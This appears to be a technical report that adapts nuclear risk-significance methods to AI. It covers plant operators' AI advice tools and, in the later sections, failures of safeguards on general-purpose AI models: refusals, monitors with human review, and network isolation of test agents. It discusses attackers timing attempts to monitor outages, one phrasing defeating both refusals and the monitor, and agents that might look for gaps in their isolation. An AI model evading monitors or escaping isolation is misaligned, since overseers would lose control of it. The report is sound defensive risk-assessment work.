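For the alarm that was broken for 30 days at the invented plant, the surrogate calculation gave a ΔCDF between 7.4E-7 and 8.1E-6, depending on the HEP. Suppose a planning panel agreed that the staff could not determine the HEP well enough and approved the use of Appendix M.

The initial evaluation would set the HEP to 1. This gives 8.1E-6 and excludes Yellow and Red, provided that the alarm supported only one action and did not mislead the crew. Green remains possible, because an HEP of 0.1 gives 7.4E-7, so the attributes have to decide between Green and White:

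| Attribute | Relevant facts | Colour favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Defence in depth | The automatic system and the backup still work, but one protection against human error is gone | White, weakly |
| Safety margin | No equipment has lost capacity | Green |
| Extent of condition | The fault affects one alarm and one operator action | Green |
| Degree of degradation | The alarm does not work at all | White |
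| Exposure time | The loss lasted 30 days | Unclear without a scale |
| Recovery actions | Operators check a gauge every hour and can start the backup by hand | Depends on the time available |

Some entries matter much more than others, so counting them would be a poor way to reach a decision. Recovery is probably decisive. If core damage would take ten hours, the crew would have many chances to see the gauge, and Green would be reasonable. If it would take 40 minutes, they might not look in time, and the case for White would be strong.

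The surrogate depends on the same facts, because the time available also affects the HEP. The two methods therefore agree when the evidence about the gauge is clear. When the evidence is unclear, the surrogate has the advantage of giving a threshold. The staff would rate the finding White only if they believed the crew would fail more than about 13% of the time.

The methods differ more over exposure time. If the HEP is 0.1, the surrogate changes from Green to White after 41 days. Under the Appendix M guidance, a panel could reasonably give losses of 30 and 50 days the same colour or different ones. Under the 2016 scoring system, a 30-day loss would not have counted towards exposure time, because that criterion began at six months. But the alarm's complete failure would probably have scored high for degree of degradation, making the finding White even if the crew had ten hours to look at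 the gauge.

Appendix M is more useful when losing the alarm has effects the surrogate cannot represent. Suppose the same fault had also left a believable false reading on the gauge. Setting the HEP for starting the backup to 1 would no longer give an upper bound on the risk, since the crew might switch off the automatic system. Staff could not rule out Yellow, and they could count the false reading under both defence against human error and extent of condition. They would still have to judge how likely the crew was to believe the reading.

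## Losing an AI tool that plant operators rely on

An AI tool that diagnoses faults and recommends a response supports more of the operators' work than an alarm does, so losing it can affect them in more ways. A plant's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) already includes events for equipment failures and operator errors, which analysts can adjust when such a tool fails. Whether raising a human error probability (HEP) is the right adjustment depends on what the plant uses the tool for and how the tool fails.

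### AI in plants today

Staff at most US reactors use AI tools, mainly to search documents and prepare paperwork. Language models from two suppliers, Atomic Canyon and Nuclearn, are not used to run the plants, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article excerpted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

Atomic Canyon made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant available across the North American fleet in August 2026, after a six-month pilot (Atomic Canyon, 2026). The assistant searches technical documents, regulations and reports of past events, and cites the records behind its answers. A troubleshooting function was still in development. *AI at work* (Burkett, 2025) describes tools that Southern Nuclear employees have built for maintenance, operations and performance reviews.

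Fault diagnosis is closer to plant operations. In July, Nuclearn (2026) launched a product that combines sensor readings with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose equipment problems and tell nuisance alarms from real ones. The company claimed that several plants were already using it and that response times had improved significantly, but gave no figures. Advice for operators is at an earlier stage. In a separate August announcement, Nuclearn (2026) listed operator decision support among the tools it planned to build with data from plant simulators.

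Researchers are also testing AI for condition monitoring, which means checking a component's sensor readings for early signs of failure. For the NRC, they built and evaluated a detector that learns from readings taken during normal operation and alerts staff to anomalies. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes an exercise in which one national laboratory prepared a mock application for an AI safety system and another developed a way to evaluate it.

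### What regulators have said

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They use AI advice in the control room as an example and acknowledge that no specific standards cover it. They would expect the plant's owner to apply the nearest existing standards, look for gaps and find ways to manage the remaining risk. They state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component.

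A month later, the NRC released an assessment that found its regulations and more than 500 guides generally sufficient for AI. The contractor identified potential gaps in 71 of the guides, including on training and human factors. An NRC working group then considered how to fill the gaps. Dennis (2025) reports in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* that the group preferred new guidance and put new regulations among its least favoured options. Dennis also observes that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete.

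UK work is also at an early stage. ONR (2026) finished a seven-month trial of ways to regulate AI for computer vision and data classification. *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which ONR commissioned from the consultancy Adelard, rates advisory systems as low risk on its scale of autonomy. But it adds that such a system could pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions.

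The NRC's public summary of its AI work, which the agency last reviewed in November 2026, mentions no guidance for representing an AI tool in a PRA or the Significance Determination Process (SDP). (The summary calls AI "super intelligence", a term that federal agencies adopted after an executive order in September.) The NRC has a draft method for deciding how closely to examine condition monitoring, based on the component's importance to risk, what the monitoring does, what a failure could cause and how mature the technology is. These factors determine how much scrutiny a tool gets before a plant uses it, but they do not give a ΔCDF after it fails.

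Once an AI tool has stopped working, its failure probability is 1, so the lack of an earlier estimate need not prevent a severity rating. The missing number is the operators' HEP without the tool. The failure might still not get a colour, because the SDP rates only findings in which the owner failed to meet a requirement, and there may be no requirement that covers an optional advice tool.

### A tool that stops working

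Suppose the owner of the invented plant installs an AI tool that monitors the sensors, recognizes when the automatic system has failed and recommends starting the backup. The tool then breaks down for 30 days, and everyone knows that it is unavailable. The analyst first lists the decisions that relied on it:

| Who used the tool, and for what | Possible effect of losing it | What to change in the model |
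|---|---|---|
| Operators, to diagnose a fault after a disturbance | They miss the fault or respond late | The HEP of every action that depends on the diagnosis |
| Operators, to correct a problem before the plant has to shut down | More disturbances | The frequency of the initiating event |
| Engineers, to decide what to repair | Worn equipment stays in service | The failure probability of that equipment |

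A higher HEP represents only the first of these effects. CNSC, ONR and NRC give an example in which an AI system recommends less maintenance on a turbine, the turbine trips more often, and the reactor's safety systems have to respond more often. Suppose bad maintenance advice at the invented plant doubled both the frequency of disturbances and the failure probability of the automatic system. The core damage frequency (CDF) would rise from 1E-6 to 4E-6 a year. Over a full year, ΔCDF would be 3E-6, which is White, even though the operators were as reliable as before.

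For the operators' diagnosis, several of SPAR-H's performance shaping factors could change:

- Ergonomics, which includes software, because a source of information has gone.
- Available time, if operators need longer to reach a diagnosis by themselves.
- Complexity, if they now have to combine many readings that the tool used to combine for them.
- Procedures, if the tool also found the right procedure and they have no quick way to look it up.
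- Experience and training, if they have rarely practised without the tool.

Using all five would usually count the same loss several times. Ergonomics is the obvious choice, but its multiplier of 50 for a missing display is hard to justify if the plant still has its old alarms and gauges. The plant's HEP was 0.01 before it had the tool. Multiplying this by 50 gives 0.5, so operators who lost the tool would be 50 times as likely to fail as they were before it was installed.

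A better starting point is the HEP from before the tool was installed. If the tool had lowered the HEP to 0.002, losing it would raise the HEP back to 0.01, and ΔCDF for 30 days would be 6.6E-8, which is Green. The analyst can limit the possible increase without knowing how much the tool had helped. A perfect tool would have reduced the HEP from 0.01 to zero, so losing it could add at most 1E-6 a year. Since exposure time is normally limited to one year, the finding could not be worse than Green.

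This limit holds only if operators can still do what they could do before they had the tool. It fails if the owner removed old displays, cut staff or let training lapse because the tool seemed to make them unnecessary.

### Operators who have lost practice

Operators who let a tool diagnose every fault get less practice at doing it themselves. Adelard warns of a gradual loss of safety skills across the industry. CNSC, ONR and NRC also describe complacency, in which operators stop checking a system because it usually works and so are no longer an effective backup to it. The three regulators suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI supports and training staff to recognize AI failures.

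Skill loss makes the old HEP too low as an estimate of how operators would perform now. In the table below, the tool had kept the HEP at 0.002, and the analyst considers four values for operators without it:

| HEP without the tool | ΔCDF for 30 days | ΔCDF for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (old skills intact) | 6.6E-8 (Green) | 8.0E-7 (Green) |
| 0.05 | 3.9E-7 (Green) | 4.8E-6 (White) |
| 0.2 | 1.6E-6 (White) | 2.0E-5 (Yellow) |
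| 1 | 8.2E-6 (White) | 1.0E-4 (Yellow) |

A higher HEP can represent this loss of skill if the analyst estimates it for today's operators. For a year-long outage, an HEP slightly above the old value, 0.012, is enough to move the finding out of Green. Setting the HEP to 1, as the NRC staff did for lost alarms in 1993, still gives an upper bound on the harm from omitting this one action. The operators may also have become worse at diagnosing faults elsewhere in the plant, so the analyst has to look for other actions that depended on the tool.

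Part of the risk remains after the tool is repaired, because the repair does not restore the operators' skills and they will be no better prepared for the next outage. The SDP calculation includes risk only until the tool works again, so the analyst would have to treat inadequate training as a separate deficiency if the owner had failed to meet a training requirement.

### Wrong advice

Operators usually notice when a tool stops working but may not notice when its advice is wrong. Adelard distinguishes failures that people or conventional monitors can easily detect from failures that produce plausible but wrong output, and cautions against assuming that an operator will intervene in the second case.

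If the tool wrongly indicates that the automatic system is working, operators may not start the backup. This is an omission, so a higher HEP can represent it. The HEP may need to be higher than if the tool had stopped working, because the wrong indication gives operators a reason not to look further.

Frequent false warnings can also lead to omissions. Adelard points out that they stress operators and undermine confidence in the system. Operators may then ignore correct advice, which again raises the HEP.

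The tool's advice could lead operators to do something harmful, such as switching off the automatic system while it is working. The analyst has to add an event for this error of commission, because the model has none and a higher HEP cannot represent it. The event's probability is the share of disturbances in which the tool gives the harmful advice, multiplied by the chance that operators follow it. In the event tree, the event has to disable both the automatic system and the backup.

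The new event can easily account for most of the result. If the tool gives the harmful advice in one disturbance out of 20 and operators follow it one time in five, they act on it in 1% of disturbances. In the earlier example of a false reading, the same rate made a 30-day finding Yellow.

Even very rare harmful advice could take the finding out of Green. Over 30 days, it would be enough for operators to act on such advice in about one disturbance in 8,200. If operators always followed the tool's advice, researchers would need to simulate about 25,000 disturbances without a harmful recommendation to show with 95% confidence that such recommendations were rarer than this. The simulated disturbances would also have to resemble real ones. CNSC, ONR and NRC are right to doubt that testing alone can give significant assurance about most AI systems.

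They suggest designing the wider plant to limit the damage, for instance with a conventional system that restricts the AI's possible outputs. At the invented plant, an interlock could prevent operators from switching off the automatic system while the reactor needs it. The analyst could then multiply the probability of the harmful action by the probability that the interlock fails, as long as the AI tool cannot also disable the interlock.

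### Gradual deterioration

AI tools can become less accurate without breaking down. CNSC, ONR and NRC say this can happen when the plant's data stops resembling the model's training data, or when the model no longer matches the equipment it represents. Replacing a pump could have either effect. Developers also retrain some systems, which can make earlier test results obsolete.

A higher HEP can represent the deterioration if the tool only supports operators' diagnoses. But the HEP changes over time, so the analyst should use its average increase to calculate ΔCDF. Suppose the operators' HEP rises steadily from 0.002 to 0.2 over 200 days because they trust increasingly poor advice. The average increase is 0.099 and ΔCDF is 5.4E-6, which is White. The NRC's rule of counting half the interval for gradual wear gives the same answer if the analyst uses the full increase of 0.198. But if nearly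 all the deterioration happened in the first few days, counting half the interval would underestimate ΔCDF, which would be close to 1.1E-5, or Yellow.

Analysts need evidence of when the tool began to deteriorate. Plants test standby pumps at regular intervals, and they could test an AI tool the same way, by giving it a fixed set of recorded faults with known diagnoses. The date of the last successful test would limit the exposure time. If an update caused the problem, it began on the date of the update, and the analyst should count the whole period since then rather than half of it.

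If the tool monitors equipment, its gradual failure needs a different surrogate. A condition monitor that misses wear in the automatic system leaves the operators' HEP unchanged but makes the system more likely to fail. Doubling the system's failure probability doubles the plant's CDF.

### One model behind many decisions

An AI tool may recommend several actions based on one diagnosis, and if that diagnosis is wrong, the actions may all fail together. In the earlier example of the backup and the valve, each action had an HEP of 0.01, so the probability of both errors was 1E-4 if they were independent.

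Now suppose the tool gives a wrong diagnosis in one disturbance out of 1,000, and operators who believe it take neither action. If the analyst adds this chance to each HEP separately, the probability of both errors rises by only 21%, to 1.2E-4. The correct probability is 1.1E-3, about 11 times the original. The analyst therefore has to add the wrong diagnosis as one basic event that causes both errors.

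A shared tool can also make the usual rules for dependence too optimistic. Analysts normally assume less dependence after a shift change, but the change may not reduce it much if the new crew consults the same tool and sees the same wrong diagnosis. The analyst should ask what other evidence the new crew would use and whether it comes from the same sensors the tool relies on.

CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that AI systems installed at several reactor sites could fail from a common cause. The SDP calculates risk separately for each reactor, so it can understate the combined risk. If a faulty update to a shared model produced a ΔCDF of 8E-7 at each of 50 reactors, every finding would be Green, but the expected number of core damage accidents across the 50 would rise by 4E-5.

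Changing the HEP for a single plant cannot represent that total. The NRC's colour thresholds apply to one reactor, so the agency would need to add the results across plants and decide how to judge the sum. Appendix M's extent-of-condition attribute could let managers consider a shared fault, but it sets no threshold for a fleet.

### Measuring performance without the tool

To choose a human error probability (HEP), an analyst needs to know how current operators perform when the tool is missing or wrong, which evaluating the software alone cannot show. A detector might find 95% of faults in a test, but the test would not measure whether operators would find the other 5%, or whether they would have found most of the 95% without help. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency exercise on AI for real-time monitoring concluded that explaining an AI system's output is not enough where the safety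 consequences are higher, according to ANS's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*.

Adelard lists over-reliance, second-guessing and reduced awareness of the plant's condition as risk factors, without giving rates for them. A simulator experiment could supply the rates by putting similar crews through the same accident under four conditions:

| Crews' usual practice | Tool during the accident | What the result would show |
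|---|---|---|
| Use the tool | Working | HEP with the tool |
| Use the tool | Unavailable | HEP after losing it |
| Use the tool | Wrong | How often crews follow bad advice |
| Work without the tool | Unavailable | HEP of crews with unaided practice |

Comparing the second and fourth groups would measure skill loss, provided the crews otherwise had similar experience. Without the fourth group, researchers could show that the tool helps, but not whether using it had made crews worse at working alone.

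The number of crews needed depends on the size of the effect. Fourteen crews, as in the Halden study, could usually distinguish an HEP of 0.1 from 0.5. They would be too few to tell whether skill loss had raised an HEP from 0.01 to 0.1, because even at 0.1 there would be a 23% chance that no crew failed. With 45 crews, researchers could choose 0.1 if at least two crews failed and 0.01 otherwise. They would be wrong about 7% of the time if the true HEP were 0.01 and about 5% if it were 0.1.

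Few plants have 45 crews, but several plants that use the same tool could pool their results. Operators already train in simulators regularly, so instructors could switch the tool off in some sessions and have it give wrong advice in others. Operators would also get practice working without the tool.

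## Rating failures of safeguards on general-purpose AI models

When a nuclear plant loses an AI tool, analysts can use the plant's existing risk model, which covers core damage accidents. General-purpose AI models, which handle tasks from drafting letters to writing software, have no equivalent that developers and regulators agree on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods.

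These models do have safeguards that can fail. An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use them, isolate them from outside networks and have staff review suspicious conversations. To rate the loss of a safeguard with a surrogate, an analyst needs:

- a baseline model of how often harm occurs while the safeguards work
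- a defined end state for the model to count, as core damage is for a reactor
- an event in the model that the safeguard supports
- a known exposure time
- agreed thresholds that turn the result into a rating

### Risk levels from bands of likelihood and harm

The closest relative of a nuclear PRA comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors work through a list of what the AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they write scenarios as chains of steps that end in harm, and estimate each step given the ones before it:

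P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

If these probabilities were 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1, the scenario would have a probability of 5 in 10,000 over the period of the assessment. Assessors record only a band, in this case between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They also choose one of six levels of harm, and a table converts the two choices into a risk level from 0 to 9. They can base their estimates on test results, similar past events or expert judgment. If team members still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate.

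Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But a severity rating based on these bands may not show the change an analyst wants to measure, because the change can fall within a single band.

Assessors list safeguards among their assumptions about the system, along with facts such as whether it has direct internet access. Unless they also include a safeguard as a step in a scenario, they are assuming that it works, so the baseline puts no limit on how much risk its failure could add.

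### Expected losses from cyber attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and calculate a loss in dollars. Their project, led by the research organization SaferAI, covers nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

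For example, if ten attackers each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $10 million a year.

The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Murray and colleagues considered drawing detailed trees of particular networks, as a nuclear analyst would, but they had too little data and would have needed too many expert estimates.

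The baseline figures came from threat reports, case studies and other records, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking problems of a given difficulty, because no data connect test scores to real attacks. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for this use of expert judgment.

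The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They studied one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability, discuss these 50 estimates with the others and then revise them. Each estimate included a best guess, a plausible range and the expert's confidence in that range. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

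A computer then drew values at random from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, repeating this many times to produce a distribution of annual losses.

In the ransomware scenario, the human and simulated experts' probabilities differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI multiplied the total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. On the NRC's scale, a difference that large would move any White or Yellow finding by at least one colour.

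The models estimated a higher loss with current AI in seven of the nine scenarios and a lower loss in the other two. Murray and colleagues attribute the two decreases partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to a statistical problem. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average. If the width of a range can reverse the apparent effect of AI, it could easily hide the effect of one safeguard. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

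### Adding a safeguard to the cyber models

The cyber models give safeguards no credit, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI. Murray and colleagues propose to add a factor for the probability that an attacker gets this access. The factor should apply only to the losses that AI adds, since attackers who can't use the AI may still attack without it. If *R*₀ is the annual loss without AI, *R*₁ is the loss with unrestricted AI, and *a* is the probability of access, then:

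expected annual loss = *R*₀ + *a*(*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Losing the safeguard raises *a* to 1, so the added loss is (1 − *a*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀) × exposure time in years. Suppose *R*₀ is $10 million, *R*₁ is $16 million and the safeguard is out for 30 days:

| Probability of access while the safeguard works | Added loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $444,000 |
| 0.5 | $247,000 |
| 0.9 | $49,000 |

The automatic system at the hypothetical plant had been nearly perfect, so its earlier reliability hardly affected the rating. An AI safeguard may be far from perfect. Murray and colleagues left the access factor out because determined attackers can currently get past the safeguards on most models. If that is true, *a* is close to 1 and losing the safeguard adds little risk, mainly because it provided little protection.

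An analyst who doesn't know *a* can set it to zero. This gives $493,000, which should be a ceiling, as for any function given no credit. But that figure could be too low if *R*₁ is underestimated. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current models of AI risk may give only lower bounds, since they cover a fraction of the ways in which harm could occur. The calculation also assumes that attackers had no other route to the same capability, so it overstates the added loss if they could have used a competitor's model.

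### Modelling the safeguards directly

Jackson and colleagues also describe a method that may not need a surrogate. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables leading to it. Defences can be variables, so an analyst could mark a monitor as failed and recalculate the risk, much as a nuclear analyst sets a basic event to TRUE.

The probabilities in a Bayesian network are hard to fill in. A yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 of them, one for each combination. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods after a defence improves.

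| What a surrogate needs | Bands of likelihood and harm | Cyber attack models | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | Assessors build one for each system | Nine kinds of attack, with no credit for safeguards | Analysts build one for each threat |
| End state | Several kinds of harm on one scale | Annual loss in dollars | Crossing a chosen risk threshold |
| Event that the safeguard supports | Only if assessors make it a step | Attackers' access to the AI, if analysts add it | The safeguard itself |
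| Thresholds for a failed safeguard | None | None | None yet, though setting risk thresholds is the method's purpose |

Developers may often know the exposure time better than plant owners do, although it does not come from any of these models. For example, a software log can show the minute a monitor stopped. Weaknesses in refusal training are harder to date. A phrase that defeats the training may have worked since the model's release, but it adds to the risk only once somebody finds it. If a developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, the exposure may never end, because people keep their copies.

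### A monitor that fails for 30 days

Suppose people make 100 harmful attempts a year to misuse an AI model. The model's refusals miss 1% of them, so one attempt a year gets through. A monitor alerts a human reviewer, who misses 5% of the attempts that get past the refusals and stops the rest. The expected number of harmful completions, in which the attacker gets what they asked for, is:

100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year

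The monitor then fails for 30 days. The model has no event for it, so the analyst uses the reviewer's miss rate as a surrogate and sets it to 1. The expected number of completions rises by:

100 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.05) × 30/365 = 0.078

This is an upper bound if the reviewer was the only thing that depended on the monitor and if attackers and refusals stay the same. If reports from users still led the reviewer to half of the cases, the rise would be lower, at 0.037.

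The developer may also use the monitor's alerts to close attackers' accounts. Without the monitor, people whose accounts would have been closed can keep trying, so the analyst also has to raise the assumed number of attempts. If attempts rise tenfold because the gap becomes known, the increase is 0.82.

The seriousness of an increase of 0.078 depends on how much damage a completion causes. At $1 million of damage per completion, the added expected loss is $78,000, and at $1 billion it is $78 million. Nuclear analysts avoid most of this problem because they count only one kind of accident. An AI developer could count completions of one kind of request, such as help with a particular class of cyber attack, but would then need a separate scale for each kind.

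Even the average damage can mislead. Suppose one kind of completion always causes $10 million of damage, while another causes $10 billion one time in 1,000 and nothing otherwise. Both have the same expected loss. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount, which would distinguish these cases.

### Attackers who respond to the failure

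A nuclear analyst can treat most initiating events as independent of the state of the safety equipment. A broken diesel generator does not make a storm more likely to bring down a power line. However, people who want to misuse an AI model have a reason to act when a safeguard is down.

Attackers could raise the risk without making more attempts. If they saved all 100 of the year's attempts for the 30 days without a monitor, the expected number of successes would be 1 instead of 0.05. A calculation that spreads the attempts evenly over the year would leave out this increase.

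An upper bound therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts, and past records cannot provide one. A developer might use a technical limit, such as the number of requests the service can process in 30 days, but this could be millions, which would make the bound valid but too high to be useful. Capping the number of requests per account would help only if attackers could not open more accounts.

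Attackers also learn from their failures. The 1% miss rate for refusals is an average over many methods, most of which fail. If an attacker tries 100 different methods, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 63%. Once a method works, the attacker can use it again. If the 50th attempt succeeds and the next 50 copy it, 51 of the 100 attempts get past the refusals, even though the developer measured a miss rate of 1%.

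Defenders also respond, for example by blocking a method once they notice it. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding time steps and responses to the risk models, or simulating individual attackers and defenders, but both require more estimates. The alternative is to keep a simple risk model and revise it whenever a new AI model or method of attack appears. For a failed monitor, a developer could at least calculate the result for several numbers of attempts and report which number it considers most likely.

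The developer can also count attempts during the outage, because refusals are still recorded while the monitor is down. At the usual rate, about eight attempts would arrive in 30 days, and chance alone would produce 16 or more only about 1% of the time. A tenfold rise would be obvious, but the developer could easily miss a doubling, which would produce at least 16 attempts only slightly more than half the time. The count also leaves out attempts that look harmless, which are the ones most likely to succeed.

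### Safeguards with the same weakness

Multiplying the refusals' miss rate by the monitor's assumes that attempts that get past the refusals are no harder for the monitor to recognize. This is doubtful, because a request that hides its purpose well enough to avoid a refusal may also look harmless to the monitor, especially if the developer built the monitor from a model similar to the one that refuses, or trained the two on similar examples.

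Suppose the 5% figure came from a test on ordinary harmful requests, but the monitor and reviewer together miss half of the requests that get past the refusals. The baseline is then 0.5 completions a year, ten times the original estimate. The 30-day outage adds 0.041, about half as much as before. The outage would get a less severe rating because the monitor was catching less than the developer believed, and the larger problem would be the weakness that existed before the outage.

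That weakness could also make both safeguards fail together. If a new method defeats the refusals and the monitor for 30 days, all the attempts succeed:

| What fails for 30 days | Rise in harmful completions |
|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.41 |
| Monitor and reviewer | 0.078 |
| Both | 8.2 |

The last figure is 17 times the sum of the other two. At a plant, the analyst would look for a shared cause, such as a common battery or a maintenance error. For an AI model, the shared cause may be a way of phrasing a request, which the developer can't find by inspecting equipment.

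Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their parameters as independent and that this is rarely justified. The number of pairs to check grows quickly, from ten pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem by having experts estimate each step of an attack assuming the previous step succeeded, and in light of the AI's test scores. This helps represent an AI model that is good at several steps at once, but not two safeguards that fail for the same reason.

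Developers have an advantage over plant owners in measuring such links. They can replay thousands of recorded attempts against the refusals and the monitor together, while a simulator study may have only 14 crews. But the recorded attempts use old methods, and an attacker who has read about the safeguards will look for a new one.

### An isolation failure

With network isolation, the threat may come from the AI system itself. Suppose a developer tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, in an environment meant to have no internet access, but a configuration error leaves a connection open for 60 days.

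Under the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, the absence of internet access would be a recorded assumption, so every scenario that relied on it would need a new estimate. To calculate the added risk, the developer needs to know how often agents try to reach outside systems. Suppose it runs 10,000 tests a year and an agent makes such an attempt in one of every 1,000. Isolation normally stops all but one attempt in 1,000, so the expected number of successful contacts is 0.01 a year. If isolation fails for 60 days, the expected number rises by about 1.6.

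This calculation assumes that the tests are spread evenly and are all alike. If the developer ran 4,000 hacking tests during the 60 days, and agents tried to reach outside systems in one in 50 of them, the expected number of such tests would be 80. The number of tests of each kind is therefore a better measure of exposure than the number of days, just as running hours are for some pumps.

Records made while the isolation worked may also be a poor guide to the number of attempts after it fails. An agent whose connection is blocked may go back to its task, but one that gets through may find more systems to contact. Jackson and colleagues say that the risks analysts should model include systems that deliberately evade safeguards. If an agent could look for gaps in its isolation, the frequency of attempts would depend on the safeguard that failed, as it does with human attackers.

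The surrogate counts contacts, most of which might do no damage. Estimating the loss from a contact also requires estimating what the agent would do and how well the outside system could defend itself. After the event, the developer may know what happened in this one case. That outcome is useful evidence, but it does not settle the severity, because an isolation failure that harmed nobody could have been just as dangerous as one that did.

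The qualitative attributes in the NRC's Appendix M need no such estimates. For defence in depth, a panel would ask what else stood between the agents and outside systems, such as limits on their passwords or a person watching the tests. Extent of condition would depend on how many test environments had the same error. The complete loss of isolation favours a higher rating, but a lower one would be easier to justify if staff could notice and stop an agent within minutes. Safety margin is harder to apply, because a connection is either open or closed.

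These questions would help the developer decide what to fix, but they would not give a panel a boundary between two ratings. The NRC's panels at least have a Green limit in mind and a record of earlier findings, and they are independent of the plant's owner. An AI developer that rated its own isolation failure would have the best information and a reason to choose a low rating. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted evaluators who do not also sell services to the developer.

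### Severity tests now in use

Developers' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for capability. According to Murray and colleagues, a developer typically tests what a model can do and adds protections once it passes a certain level. These thresholds indicate when a safeguard is needed, but they do not measure its failure, because a model does not become more capable when its monitor breaks.

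Legal tests are based more on end states. Jackson and colleagues describe California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, as requiring developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments. Catastrophic risks are those that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also covers severe harms and requires developers to report critical safety incidents. In the European Union, the code of practice under the AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods.

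The SB 53 figures are thresholds for the size of a harm and do not include a probability, so they cannot distinguish a monitor that failed for an hour from one that failed for a year. On the harm scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, both figures fall in the second-lowest of six levels, which runs from 20 deaths or $200 million up to 700 deaths or $7 billion. A failure could therefore meet California's definition of catastrophic even if its worst outcome were near the bottom of that scale.

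In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of individual flaws, and the OWASP Foundation is developing a version for AI. These scores describe the flaw, so they do not increase however long the flaw stays open.

The risk levels of Wisakanto and colleagues combine harm with likelihood, which makes them the nearest match to a nuclear rating. The table applies them to the 30-day monitor outage over an assessment period of one year:

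| Situation | Chance of at least one harmful completion | Risk level if the harm is in the second band | Risk level if the harm is in the third band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor works all year | 5% | 5 | 6 |
| Monitor out for 30 days | 12% | 5 | 7 |
| Monitor out, tenfold attempts | 58% | 5 | 7 |

For harm in the second band, the chance rises almost twelvefold but the risk level stays the same. The top likelihood band runs from 10% to 100%, so it also hides most of the difference between the last two rows. These bands may be adequate for assessing a whole system, which is what the framework is meant for. A test for failed safeguards would have to subtract the baseline, as the NRC does, and then apply its thresholds to the difference.

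### Whether to put numbers on safeguard failures

Murray and colleagues argue that a developer who does not measure risk can't know how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. They also think published numbers help experts find exactly where they disagree. In their own study, for example, the nine experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Similarly, a failed safeguard's miss rate has a maximum, but the number of attempts does not.

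Supporters can also point to the nuclear industry, where the first large risk study appeared in 1975 and analysts spent decades improving the methods. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it reveals assumptions and missing evidence.

The main objection is that nobody can check the results. The catastrophes in the risk models have not happened, and records of smaller incidents are poor. Nuclear analysts also have few core damage accidents to study, but they can check their failure rates for pumps and valves against years of tests. AI developers could check some parts of their models similarly. Jackson and colleagues propose controlled studies of how much an AI model helps novice hackers, and a developer could test reviewers with and without a monitor. Neither kind of test would show how many people will attack next year.

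Another objection is that language models used as experts, though cheap and available, may share blind spots with the systems whose risks they estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that this problem could grow as models become more capable and better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. The low estimates in the ransomware scenario are already a reason for caution, though the human experts could also have been wrong.

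How much these objections matter depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues distinguish enforcing a threshold, which may need an upper bound, from choosing priorities, which may need only a rough estimate of direction. In the invented case, losing the refusals adds 4.95 completions a year and losing the monitor adds 0.95. Losing the refusals adds about five times as many completions whether there are 100 attempts a year or 10,000, so the developer can decide which safeguard to repair first without knowing the number of attempts.

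That ranking holds only if both failures attract the same number of attempts. If news of the broken monitor led to more than five times as many attempts as the broken refusals did, repairing the monitor would become more urgent.
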